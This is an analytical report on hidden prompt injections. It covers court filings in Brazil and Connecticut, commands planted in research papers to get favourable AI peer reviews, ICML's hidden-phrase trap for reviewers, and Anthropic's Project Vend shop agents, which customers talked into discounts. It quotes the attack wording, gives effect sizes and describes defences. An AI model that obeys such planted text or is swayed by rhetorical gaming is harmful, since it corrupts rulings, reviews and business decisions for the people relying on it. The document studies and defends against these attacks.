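The first case was an employment claim by a man in Parauapebas, a city in the northern Brazilian state of Pará, who said he had worked for three years without formal registration. Through two lawyers, he claimed R$842,500.87 in overtime, severance and other payments. According to Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon*, the employer never filed a defence or came to the hearing.

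The petition contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any artificial intelligence to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other command it received. On 12 May 2026, Judge Luiz Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior awarded the worker part of his claim and fined the lawyers 10% of the claim's value, about R$84,250 (roughly $16,000). He also reported them to the bar association and to the regional labour court's oversight office. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* calls the judgment Brazil's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection.

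A regional labour court in Brazil developed a generative AI tool called Galileu, and the council that oversees the country's labour courts then extended it to others. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, says Galileu helps judges and their staff draft rulings. A command hidden in a petition could therefore reach a language model that helps draft the ruling.

### Which AI the command was meant for

Zeller, in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, describes the command as an attempt to manipulate the court's AI, but the wording suggests a different target. In Brazilian procedure, a *contestação* is the defendant's answer to a claim, and the defendant's lawyer, not the judge, contests the petition and challenges its documents. On the most literal reading, the command was meant for a chatbot that the employer's lawyer would use to draft a defence, and it was supposed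 to make that defence weak and leave the worker's documents unchallenged.

The judge found that the lawyers had aimed at "any AI system used by the opposing party or by the court itself" (in the translation Zeller used). The opponent's AI is the likelier target, because the command describes a defendant's job. But the court's AI could also have been a target, since a court tool that obeyed the command might have treated the documents as undisputed. The verbs are also weak evidence of the target, because the command's author misspelled the Portuguese word for "attention" and may not have chosen them with much care.

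If so, the attack targeted the employer's monitor, and no protection built into Galileu would have helped. The attack could still have harmed the judge, because judges rely on defendants to dispute weak evidence. There was no defence in this case, but a command that spoils the opponent's defence weakens the competition between parties that Milgrom and Roberts studied, without affecting anything the court controls.

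### Who found the hidden line

Sagin writes that the court noticed anomalies in the document and revealed the text by changing the font colour. Zeller, working from the translated judgment, writes that the judge was using Galileu to review the petition when it identified the white text. Marques also credits Galileu. Lerer says that a clerk changed the font colour after Galileu had processed the file. Galileu probably flagged the text and the clerk then made it readable, which would fit all four accounts.

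Zeller also repeats a stronger claim from the Brazilian news outlet G1, that Galileu issued an alert and automatically blocked the suspicious content. If so, the case is evidence that an automatic defence worked. But Sagin, who chairs the bar association's AI committee in the state of Mato Grosso, found little public documentation of such filters in Brazilian court systems. He thinks the courts relied mainly on human review, logs and staff training. There is therefore better evidence that Galileu flagged the text than that it blocked it.

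### Why the attempt was enough

Brazil's code of civil procedure allows a fine of up to 20% of the claim for an act against the dignity of justice. The judge held that the lawyers committed the offence when they filed the document, even if no AI system read it. According to Sagin, the judge set the fine at half the maximum after weighing the seriousness of the conduct, the lack of actual harm and the need to deter others.

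Courts have a practical reason to punish the attempt itself. To prove that a hidden command had an effect, a court would have to run the same AI tool on the petition with and without the command, which it could seldom do if the tool was on the opponent's computer. If judges could punish only proven harm, most attempts would carry no risk. But punishing attempts without proof of harm limits what we can learn about capture from the judgment, since the judge has no reason to look for an effect.

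The decision to fine the lawyers personally is easier to dispute. The code generally exempts lawyers from these fines and leaves their discipline to the bar association. The judge reasoned that writing a petition is exclusively a lawyer's job, and that the client had neither the technical knowledge nor access to the draft. In his view, the exemption protects lawyers who represent their clients and does not cover one who acts as an "agent of sabotage". Sagin finds this legally solid, but it relies on an exception the code doesn't state, so a higher court could reject the fine and still think the lawyers behaved badly.

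### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

In the Connecticut case, Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in state court, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that he hid instructions in 3-point white type throughout a filing. Gizmodo's *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injections in Legal Filing* dates the filing to 26 July 2026. The hidden text told any AI model to make its output agree with the filing. The wording quoted by Alston & Bird also asked the model to reverse the chief clerk's denial of an earlier motion.

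Judge Walter Spader caught the hidden text without software. He noticed some unusual white space while reading the file on paper, according to Bush and Gray (2026) in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. He ordered Elliott to explain himself, and Elliott then hid more messages in his next filings. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* quotes these messages from the decision. One was a line of nonsense in capital letters. On the morning of the hearing, Elliott added a greeting saying he hoped the reader couldn't see it, and a hidden link to a Nosferatu video.

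Elliott told the judge that he had been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen. Some orders in his case contained only the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He said he had copied part of the instructions into a second filing by mistake, and that the later messages were a joke. Spader did not believe him.

Elliott's worry was reasonable, since a litigant can't tell from one word who or what considered the motion. His hidden text was a poor way to find out whether an AI system was reading his filings, though. He needed only a harmless request whose effect he would recognise, but he asked for the relief that the clerk had refused. Spader treated the concealment as evidence of a malicious purpose, pointing out that Elliott could have raised the court's possible use of AI openly.

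Spader wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had no effect on any ruling. The judge did use AI for other work, according to the decision, which *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes at length. He translated a Brazilian ruling on prompt injection with Google's Gemini, checked his legal authorities with AI features in the research service Westlaw, and used programs to check his spelling and syntax. No model assessed Elliott's arguments in any of these tasks.

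However, the other side's lawyers might have used AI, and Spader thought it wrong to try to "capture a tool" that a judge, a clerk or a party might rely on. He also compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, a message to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer. The comparison fits the court's AI better than the opponent's, because misleading the opponent's software is closer to tampering with the opponent's work.

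A recent Connecticut rule requires people who use AI in court documents to verify what the tool produces, mainly because language models sometimes invent cases. Spader noted that such a rule does not cover someone who corrupts the input to another person's tool. He relied instead on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings.

On 6 August, Spader took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now bring paper documents to the clerk's office in person. Spader called this "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct", as QLS Proctor's *Self rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) reports. Elliott can continue his lawsuit and still use AI to prepare his filings.

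Paper filing suits the offence because printing a document discards its text layer. If the clerk scans the page, text-recognition software will find only what a person could see. Elliott could still print a command in ordinary black type, but the judge and the other side could read it.

### What Brazil's National Justice Council recommended

Courts can't require everyone to file on paper, and Brazil's National Justice Council, which supervises the administration of the country's courts, addressed the electronic files themselves. Its AI committee issued a technical opinion on 27 May, 15 days after the Parauapebas judgment. The Council approved a technical note on 9 June and sent it to the courts three days later. The note, Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), gives guidance but does not bind judges. It also endorses Proseg-IA, a national programme to protect the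 courts' AI systems against manipulation. The programme includes a survey of vulnerabilities, security audits, contract requirements and procedures for incidents.

If a court followed the Council's advice, it would handle the Parauapebas petition roughly as follows:

1. The court's software treats the petition, its attachments and their metadata as untrusted data. It marks them off from the court's own instructions and labels each passage with its source.
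2. When it extracts the text, the software keeps a record of how each passage looks, including the size and colour of the font, the contrast with the background, the position on the page and the layer of the file. The hidden line arrives with a note that it is white on white.
3. The software separates the text that a person would normally see from anything suspicious. The AI tool works mainly from the visible text.
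4. The software preserves the hidden line, with its page number and the reason for setting it aside, so that a person can examine it later.
5. A separate system does all of this preparation before the AI tool receives the petition.
6. The AI tool replies in a fixed format. A summary has fields for the main facts, the requests, the legal grounds, the important documents, the disputed points and any uncertainties, preferably with a page reference for each.
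7. A filter outside the model checks the reply. It stops confidential information, and it can block phrases such as "I find for the claimant" from a tool that is only supposed to summarise.
8. The court logs the passages used, the reply, the versions of the model and its instructions, any alerts and the name of the user. A person reviews the result.

The Council also recommends that the court certify in the case record that it found the text, stating which document contained it, what kind of text it was and what the system did with it. The judge then decides whether to punish anyone. If the Parauapebas command was meant for the employer's lawyer, the certification is the step most likely to help the employer, because it warns people outside the court. The warning would come too late for a lawyer who had already given the petition to a chatbot.

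Keeping the visual details departs from some earlier practice. Sagin reports that the state court of Rondônia issued its own note in 2025 recommending that documents be converted to plain text. He also cites official figures from 2023 showing that a national database already held 3.6 billion court documents as plain text. Conversion makes a hidden command visible to anyone who reads the whole file, but a program can no longer detect that the words were white, which is the best evidence that somebody meant to hide them.

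The second and third steps also need some judgement. Many scanned documents have an invisible text layer for searching, so a system that set aside all invisible text would flag many innocent filings unless it first checked whether that text matched the visible page.

### Distortions that pass the checks

The Council admits output filters are necessary but not sufficient. They work when the court can define the forbidden content in advance, such as a password or a passage from the system's internal instructions, but much less well against a subtle change in meaning. In the Council's example, a summary can look impartial even though a hidden instruction has contaminated it.

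Suppose a petition relies on an unsigned contract, and a hidden command leads the AI tool to leave the missing signature out of its summary. The tool still fills in every field correctly and gives a page number for each statement, and the filter finds no forbidden words. Page references help a reviewer catch statements that the file doesn't support, but the reviewer has to read pages that the summary never cites to notice an omission.

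Human review is the remaining protection, and the Council warns that it can become "merely formal", especially in courts with many cases. A clerk who reviews 100 summaries in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, which is rarely enough to reread a long petition. The Council proposes training reviewers and showing them the sources, the suspicious passages and the points where the system was uncertain, which should make a short review more useful but doesn't give the clerk more time.

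The proposed timetable makes these weaknesses more important. The Council groups its safeguards into three levels so that courts can introduce them gradually, because it worries that courts required to do everything at once would run into technical and budget problems and comply only on paper. The first level includes human supervision, logs and basic controls on output. The second adds secure extraction and the separation of suspicious text, and the third adds more demanding measures such as tests by simulated attackers. A court at the first level therefore depends heavily on two protections that the Council itself considers inadequate, and its AI tool may still read the white text.

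Even a court that followed every recommendation would let ordinary false statements through, because they are part of the visible text. Courts already deal with those by letting the other party reply. On its most natural reading, the hidden line in Parauapebas was meant to weaken that reply.

### Defensive prompts and the question of intent

A defensive prompt is a simpler protection than the Council's. The user gives the AI tool an instruction that guards it against commands in a document. Sagin suggests that lawyers tell the model to treat the attached file only as material for analysis and to ignore any command inside it.

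A defensive prompt needs no new software, and a defendant's lawyer can use one as easily as a court can. But the model reads it in the same sequence of tokens as the petition and may still follow the hidden command instead. The Parauapebas command included an instruction to act regardless of any other command. The Council's method would remove that text before the model read it. Sagin calls his prompt simple but effective, though he gives no test results.

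Sagin also suggests a check that does not depend on the model following instructions. A lawyer can copy all the text from a PDF and paste it into an ordinary text editor, where white letters appear in black. This takes a few seconds and would have exposed the hidden line in Parauapebas.

Courts also have to distinguish hidden commands from careless use of AI. In a technical note, the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais state courts, CIJMG (2026), distinguishes them by intent. A lawyer who cites a case invented by a language model is negligent for not checking it. CIJMG regards prompt injection as inherently deliberate and a form of procedural fraud. That fits a lawyer who typed the command, but it is harder to apply to one who signed a document without knowing it contained one.

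### Later cases and what courts have adopted

Brazilian courts have punished several more lawyers since May. In June, a judge in the state of Paraíba imposed fines totalling R$32,800 (PB Agora, *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos*, 2026). An appeal judge refused to suspend them (PB Agora, *Caso inédito*, 2026). The refusal gives some support to fining lawyers directly, but the judge decided only an urgent request, not the appeal itself.

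The OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) reports that a labour court in Bahia sanctioned a lawyer in July after Galileu detected a hidden prompt. If the account is accurate, it makes Galileu's part in the Parauapebas discovery more believable. But the OECD labels the summary as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for details.

| Court | Date in 2026 | Who or what reportedly found the text | Sanction |
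|---|---|---|---|
| Labour court, Parauapebas | May | Probably Galileu, then a clerk | Fine of about R$84,250 |
| State court, Paraíba | June | The judge | Fines of R$32,800 |
| Labour court, Bahia | July | Galileu | Fines, amount not reported |
| Superior Court, Connecticut | August | The judge, reading on paper | Loss of electronic filing |
| Supreme Court of Brazil | October | The court's technical staff | Fine of R$5,000 |

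The Brazilian Supreme Court case shows the difficulty with intent. *Moraes multa advogado por usar comando oculto de IA em petição* (Freitas and Ramalho, 2026) reports that a lawyer for a man accused of taking part in the 8 January 2023 attacks on government buildings in Brasília submitted a filing with a hidden instruction to deny all of GPT's commands. The court's technical staff classed it as an attempt to manipulate the decision. Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined the lawyer, notified the bar association and asked federal prosecutors to consider whether he had committed a crime.

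The lawyer denied inserting the text. He said that he had received the finished document from a colleague at a large firm, that nobody could establish who wrote it, and that he would appeal. His account would not excuse him under the reasoning in Parauapebas, which makes a lawyer who signs a petition responsible for everything in it. It might excuse him if the offence requires intent, as CIJMG's description implies. The instruction also seems unlikely to have helped him win the case, because it does not ask for a favourable ruling and an AI tool that obeyed it might just have stopped working.

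Whether fines like these deter anyone depends on how often courts find the text. Suppose a court detects half of all hidden commands and fines the lawyer 10% of the claim, so the average fine per hidden command is 5% of the claim. A lawyer who earns 30% of whatever the client wins would still profit on average if the command raised the expected award by more than about 17% of the claim. This calculation leaves out discipline by the bar, which could cost a lawyer much more than the fine. The real detection rate is unknown because the only cases on record are those where somebody found the text.

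In July, the state court of Acre adopted the Minas Gerais note and a federal regional court's security protocol against prompt injection in legal work (Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre, *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026*, 2026). This commits the court to a policy but doesn't show whether its software can now distinguish hidden text from visible text. Finding that out would require a test with planted text, of the kind the Council recommends for its audits.

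## Hidden prompts in research papers and AI-assisted peer review

On 1 July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. All were preprints on the site arXiv, where authors post papers without waiting for peer review. In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers whether a paper deserves publication. The journal or conference is the principal, and the paper's authors are the monitored party. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to assess the paper makes the chatbot an AI monitor, often without telling the editors.

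Researchers have tested many times whether hidden text can change the verdict in peer review, a question the courts in Brazil and Connecticut did not need to test in their own cases.

### The preprints of July 2025

The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* traces the practice to a social media post from the previous November. In it, Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, suggested including a prompt to avoid harsh reviews from language models.

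Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for the known phrases and found 18 preprints, one more than Nikkei. Lin sorted the prompts into four types:

- ten papers demanded a positive review, in two cases with no negatives at all;
- three told the language model to recommend acceptance because of the paper's contributions, rigour and novelty;
- two combined these demands;
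- three gave an outline of the whole review, with four strengths to praise and only minor, easily fixed weaknesses to mention.

A search for known phrases misses prompts that are worded differently, so 18 is a minimum. Lin found no hidden prompts on four other preprint sites or in published papers.

By November 2026, there was a case involving both. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University, found an instruction in a preprint on SSRN, one of the sites Lin had searched. The authors had put it inside a graph, in tiny type of the same colour. It asked for a "balanced but ultimately good review", which would arouse less suspicion than a review with no criticism. The journal version did not contain the instruction, but the publisher, Taylor & Francis, still retracted the paper. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted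 paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the authors had confirmed inserting the instruction.

### The claim that the text was a trap

Radiology AI's *AI Manipulation of the Peer Review Process* reports that several authors withdrew their papers and some apologised after the 2025 discovery of hidden prompts. It adds that prestigious conferences had initially accepted some of the papers, though this doesn't show that the prompts helped.

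One researcher defended the practice to Nikkei as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Many journals and conferences forbid reviewers to give manuscripts to a chatbot, so by that reasoning the hidden text was meant to catch those who broke the rule. The litigant in Connecticut later made a similar claim about auditing the court.

Lin replies that a real trap would use an instruction that exposes the chatbot without helping the author, such as a request to review a different paper. The authors instead consistently chose instructions that served themselves. An author gets a good review if the prompt works and can call it a test if somebody finds it.

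This reply is convincing for the prompts Lin collected. An author who received a glowing review would have had little reason to report the reviewer. The outline prompts are especially hard to explain as traps because they included instructions to add a few small criticisms, which would make the review look more natural.

Some authors may have had the more sympathetic motive of protecting themselves from an unfair machine-written review that the rules forbade. But their prompts would also have suppressed fair criticism.

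### What planted prompts did to AI reviews

The first tests of such prompts gave different results. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a test on two papers in which a prompt like the ones on arXiv had no clear effect. The model still listed weaknesses, and it had already rated both papers 8 or more without the prompt. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a similar instruction raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35 points.

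*Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found much larger effects for some models. The researchers took one real prompt of each of Lin's types and hid it in 100 papers submitted to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Five models reviewed each paper three times and scored it out of 10. The table shows the average scores that three of the models gave without a hidden prompt, and how much each prompt changed them.

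| Hidden prompt | DeepSeek-Chat | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average score) | 7.06 | 7.03 | 5.73 |
| Positive review | +0.66 | −0.11 | +0.05 |
| Recommend acceptance | +0.92 | +0.04 | +0.82 |
| Combined | +2.80 | +1.91 | +0.20 |
| Detailed outline | +1.38 | +0.67 | +1.24 |

GPT-5 mostly resisted the prompts that began with an order to ignore all previous instructions. It was more vulnerable to the outline, which resembled a conference's reviewer guidelines. Howard's algebra quiz produced a similar pattern.

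With the combined prompt, DeepSeek raised its score by at least two points for 96% of the papers. This is the kind of repeated shift in the author's favor that the definition of capture requires, though it happened in a laboratory, not at a conference.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) reported even stronger results from ten models and 1,000 papers. A short passage calling the paper really good and asking for high scores raised the share of papers that GPT-5-mini favoured from 54% to 100%. The opposite message lowered it to zero. However, Keuper put the passage directly before the extracted text of the paper, where a model could easily mistake it for the reviewer's own request. The scored reviews are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of text hidden in a PDF.

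Even without a planted prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured 94% of the papers, while human reviewers favoured 43%. This leniency makes a model a poor reviewer, but it isn't capture, because the authors did nothing to cause it.

Newer models do not always resist hidden prompts better. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, two major machine-learning conferences. Each altered paper contained a line that looked like an ordinary notice on the page, but software read it as a command to write only a positive review. Of the papers each model had originally scored below 8, Gemini 3 Flash raised 71% to 8 or higher, while GPT-5.4 raised less than 2%.

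### How well simple defences worked

The simplest defence is to have software read an image of each page instead of the text layer. In Keuper's tests, this removed white and tiny text completely. In 2025, ChatGPT read the hidden text, but Google's Gemini website did not.

Another defence is to have the model look for planted instructions. Zhou and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek with prompts they had refined until the average score reached a perfect 10. When they asked the model to find any manipulation and then score the paper, it detected 99% of the prompts, and the average fell to 7.27, close to the original 7.06. But the model still scored 25 papers more than 1.5 points too high. It scored another 17 more than 1.5 points too low, perhaps because it lowered their scores in response to the manipulation.

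Separating detection from review worked better. A detector first removed the suspicious text, and the reviewing model then saw only the cleaned paper. This method detected 97% of the hidden prompts. Three papers still received inflated scores, and none received scores that were too low.

But authors can adapt. When Zhou and colleagues generated new prompts designed to avoid detection, the combined method found only 24 out of 100, and 30 papers scored more than 1.5 points too high. The team did not report the same test for the separate detector.

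*Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) compares detectors on 17 of the preprints that Lin identified. One that searched for text similar to known attacks flagged all 17, with no false positives. A language model acting as judge caught 65%, and a commercial moderation tool caught none. The prompts in these preprints were of a familiar kind, so the best detector may miss some as authors find new wording.

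### Changes of wording that anyone can see

None of these defences affects a paper that relies only on good presentation. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites papers to get better reviews from an AI reviewer. It can change the abstract, the discussion and the account of earlier research, but not the experiments, figures, equations or numbers. After each round, the system uses the reviewer's criticisms to plan further changes, and keeps a new version only if the reviews improve.

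Yang and colleagues tested the system on more than 500 recent preprints, with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini as reviewers. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75% of papers gained at least one point. Some of that gain could be luck, since the system kept whichever version the reviewers scored highest.

In one case, an AI reviewer gave a paper 3 out of 10 and criticized it for using only two datasets. The rewritten version called them "complementary data regimes". The reviewer then listed this as a strength and raised the score to 6, although nobody had collected more data. This kind of reframing worked better than polishing sentences or tables, but scores for papers with serious gaps in their experiments stopped rising at about 5 to 5.5.

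Rewriting the abstract alone can raise the score a paper gets from an AI reviewer. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers and left the rest of each paper unchanged. It tried three methods on each abstract, one of which deliberately exaggerated the results. For about 38% of papers, at least one method produced a statistically significant rise in the score. With three attempts per paper, chance alone could produce such a result in up to 14% of cases (1 − 0.95³), so the effect is real but smaller than the 38% figure suggests.

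Successful rewrites of the abstracts raised scores by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. Ratings of the papers' scientific soundness rose more than ratings of their presentation, even though a new abstract cannot make an experiment sounder. Optimising an abstract took about five minutes and cost $1.

The effects were smaller in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used more recent models as reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The study tested thousands of altered versions of 120 papers, most with only one feature of the writing changed. Greater emphasis on favourable comparisons raised scores by an average of 0.29 points, and more assertive claims of novelty raised them by 0.19. More cautious claims of novelty lowered scores by 0.35, which would have penalised authors who took care not to overstate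 a discovery. Some reviewing models gave lower scores after changes that were meant to raise them.

Rewriting a paper may have less effect on newer models' reviews, or Yang and colleagues may have had more success because they kept revising each paper in response to the reviewer's comments. Li, Wang and colleagues found that feedback from the AI reviewer did not reliably improve their own rewrites, which makes the second explanation a little less likely.

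Human reviewers also respond to confident writing, and a fair comparison would test them on the same rewritten papers. Conferences encourage authors to explain why their work matters, so they can hardly punish an author for doing it in the way that a model rates highest.

### New rules for authors and reviewers

Hidden commands are easier to prohibit. ICLR 2026 classed them as research misconduct, as Li, Xiong and colleagues note. According to Li, Zhang and colleagues, the computer-vision conference CVPR treated them as collusion and let its organisers reject papers that contained them without review.

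Conferences and publishers have different rules about reviewers' use of AI. CVPR 2026 banned the use of language models to write reviews, while ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of them and take responsibility for the output. Lin found in July 2025 that Elsevier prohibited AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use with disclosure.

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use them. Under the permissive policy, reviewers could use a model to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Authors could require the conservative policy for their own papers.

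### How ICML caught reviewers with hidden text

To enforce its ban, ICML relied on the same weakness as the hidden prompts in the preprints. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers chose two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. The chance of picking a particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a human reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

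The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They checked each of these reviews by hand, in case a reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text, and deleted the ones that broke the rule. They later calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review.

The penalties extended to the reviewers' own research. ICML requires each paper to nominate a qualified reviewer, so that authors share the work of reviewing. Of the 506 people, 398 were nominated reviewers, and the organisers rejected the 497 papers connected to them, about 2% of all submissions. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

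This trap passes Lin's test. The two phrases exposed the use of a language model but contained no instruction to favour anyone, and the organisers had no stake in the score. There was therefore little inconsistency in ICML using hidden instructions while other conferences banned authors from using them.

In July, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) linked to an article about scientists who use AI and object to a conference's use of hidden prompts. One reasonable objection is that the rejections also hurt co-authors who had followed the rules. The reviewers had accepted the policy in advance, but a graduate student whose senior colleague broke it might lose a year's work. The organisers acknowledged the disruption to papers that lost reviews, and said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

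Another problem is that the trap mainly catches careless reviewers. A reviewer could remove the instruction, edit out the phrases, or ask a chatbot for criticisms and rewrite them. The method was also public for almost the entire review period. *IntraGuard* (2026), which proposes defences for conference organisers, warns that text hidden by existing methods is easy to strip out of a PDF.

Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports an anonymous survey, taken after the reviews, that gives some idea of how many people the trap missed. Of the respondents under the conservative policy, 22.5% said they had used a language model anyway. ICML caught 506 people, about 3% of its more than 17,000 reviewers but a larger share of those under the ban. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the survey includes minor uses that would leave no hidden phrase in the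 review, and only 1,486 reviewers across both policies answered it.

Reviewers broke the permissive policy too, with 36.5% of respondents under it admitting to at least one forbidden use. A randomised comparison of the two policies found almost no difference in scores or final decisions. But many reviewers under each policy broke its rules, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if everyone obeyed the ban. It also does not measure how an author's hidden prompt would affect a review.

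The trap also works only if models keep following hidden instructions. If developers fix that weakness, authors will find it harder to influence reviews with hidden commands, and organisers will lose their method of catching reviewers who use AI.

### Why a secret AI reviewer is harder to protect

Some conferences have started using AI reviewers openly. The AAAI-26 conference added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according to *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). CHI 2027, a conference on human–computer interaction, is testing several AI tools while keeping people responsible for the process, according to *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

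The case for official AI reviews has become stronger. King and Worthington found them better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But a model that reviews honest papers well can still follow a hidden command, so a conference has to test both the quality of the model's reviews and its resistance to hidden commands.

A conference can guard against hidden prompts only if it knows about the model reading the papers. If it runs an official AI reviewer, it can choose a model that resists planted text, read the pages as images, remove suspicious passages and keep a record of every review. If somebody later finds a hidden command in a paper, the organisers can repeat the review without the command and see whether the score changes.

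If a reviewer secretly uploads the same paper to a chatbot, the organisers don't know which model read it, what the reviewer asked or whether the software extracted hidden text. They have no record that would let them repeat the review. Because the review has a human name on it, the editor may also treat the chatbot's opinion as an expert's independent judgement.

A reviewer who secretly uses a chatbot despite a ban has a reason not to report an attack. If the chatbot warns that the paper contains a hidden command, the reviewer may have to admit to breaking the rules in order to tell the editor. A ban can therefore make the remaining AI use more dangerous, even if it reduces the total.

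ICML holds reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, which allows it to punish them but doesn't make their chatbots any safer. Its permissive policy sets privacy requirements for the tools reviewers use, but doesn't require those tools to resist hidden text. Few reviewers would know how to test a chatbot for this, and the company that runs the chatbot has no duty to the conference.

Undisclosed use of AI in peer review may be common. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate by Pangram, a company that makes AI-text detectors, that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written. Such detectors make mistakes, so the true figure could be quite different.

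If a conference has one official AI model review every paper, authors know which model to optimise for. Rewriting an abstract works less well when authors have to guess which model a reviewer will use, although Li, Zhang and colleagues found that some rewrites also worked on other models. The conference could reduce this risk by using several models and not announcing which one will read each paper.

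Conferences can also partly protect reviewers who secretly use AI from hidden prompts by cleaning every file before sending it out. If the organisers turned each page into an image, white text and misleading fonts would no longer reach a reviewer's chatbot. The organisers could then add their own hidden phrases to catch reviewers who break the rules. Reviewers could no longer search the file, and those who use screen readers would need another version. An abstract written to get a good review from a language model would still reach the chatbot.

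## AI agents persuaded by customers, sellers and false documents

Customers and sellers can influence AI agents through the requests, claims and documents that the agents have to consider to do their jobs. Like authors who rewrite an abstract, they can do this without planting a command.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The customers were Anthropic employees, who gained whenever Claudius agreed to a lower price.

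Employees talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, and other people then used the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Because it accepted bad arguments as readily as good ones, the next customer could easily talk it out of a sound decision.

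Some losses did not result from persuasion. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost without doing any research. Claudius also did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

When employees tried to make it misbehave, Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. A request for a discount is harder to refuse on principle, because shopkeepers sometimes have good reasons to grant one. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests.

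### A supervisor built on the same model

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes what happened after the company upgraded the shop. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers' prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets and approved or denied Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, which made Cash an AI monitor.

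After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price rather than part of it. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money despite Cash, its chief executive. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

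A stricter procedure helped more. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. The check gave Claudius evidence, such as suppliers' prices, that customers couldn't change by arguing.

Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools during the same period, and its employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the figures cannot show how much each change contributed. Claudius also still accepted unsupported claims. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that Mihir had won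 the job. Anthropic had to step in and restore Cash as chief executive.

### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at The Wall Street Journal test both versions of the shop. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, described the three-week trial in an article that To Vima republished. The first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few people could message it, but it became easier to persuade after nearly 70 journalists joined.

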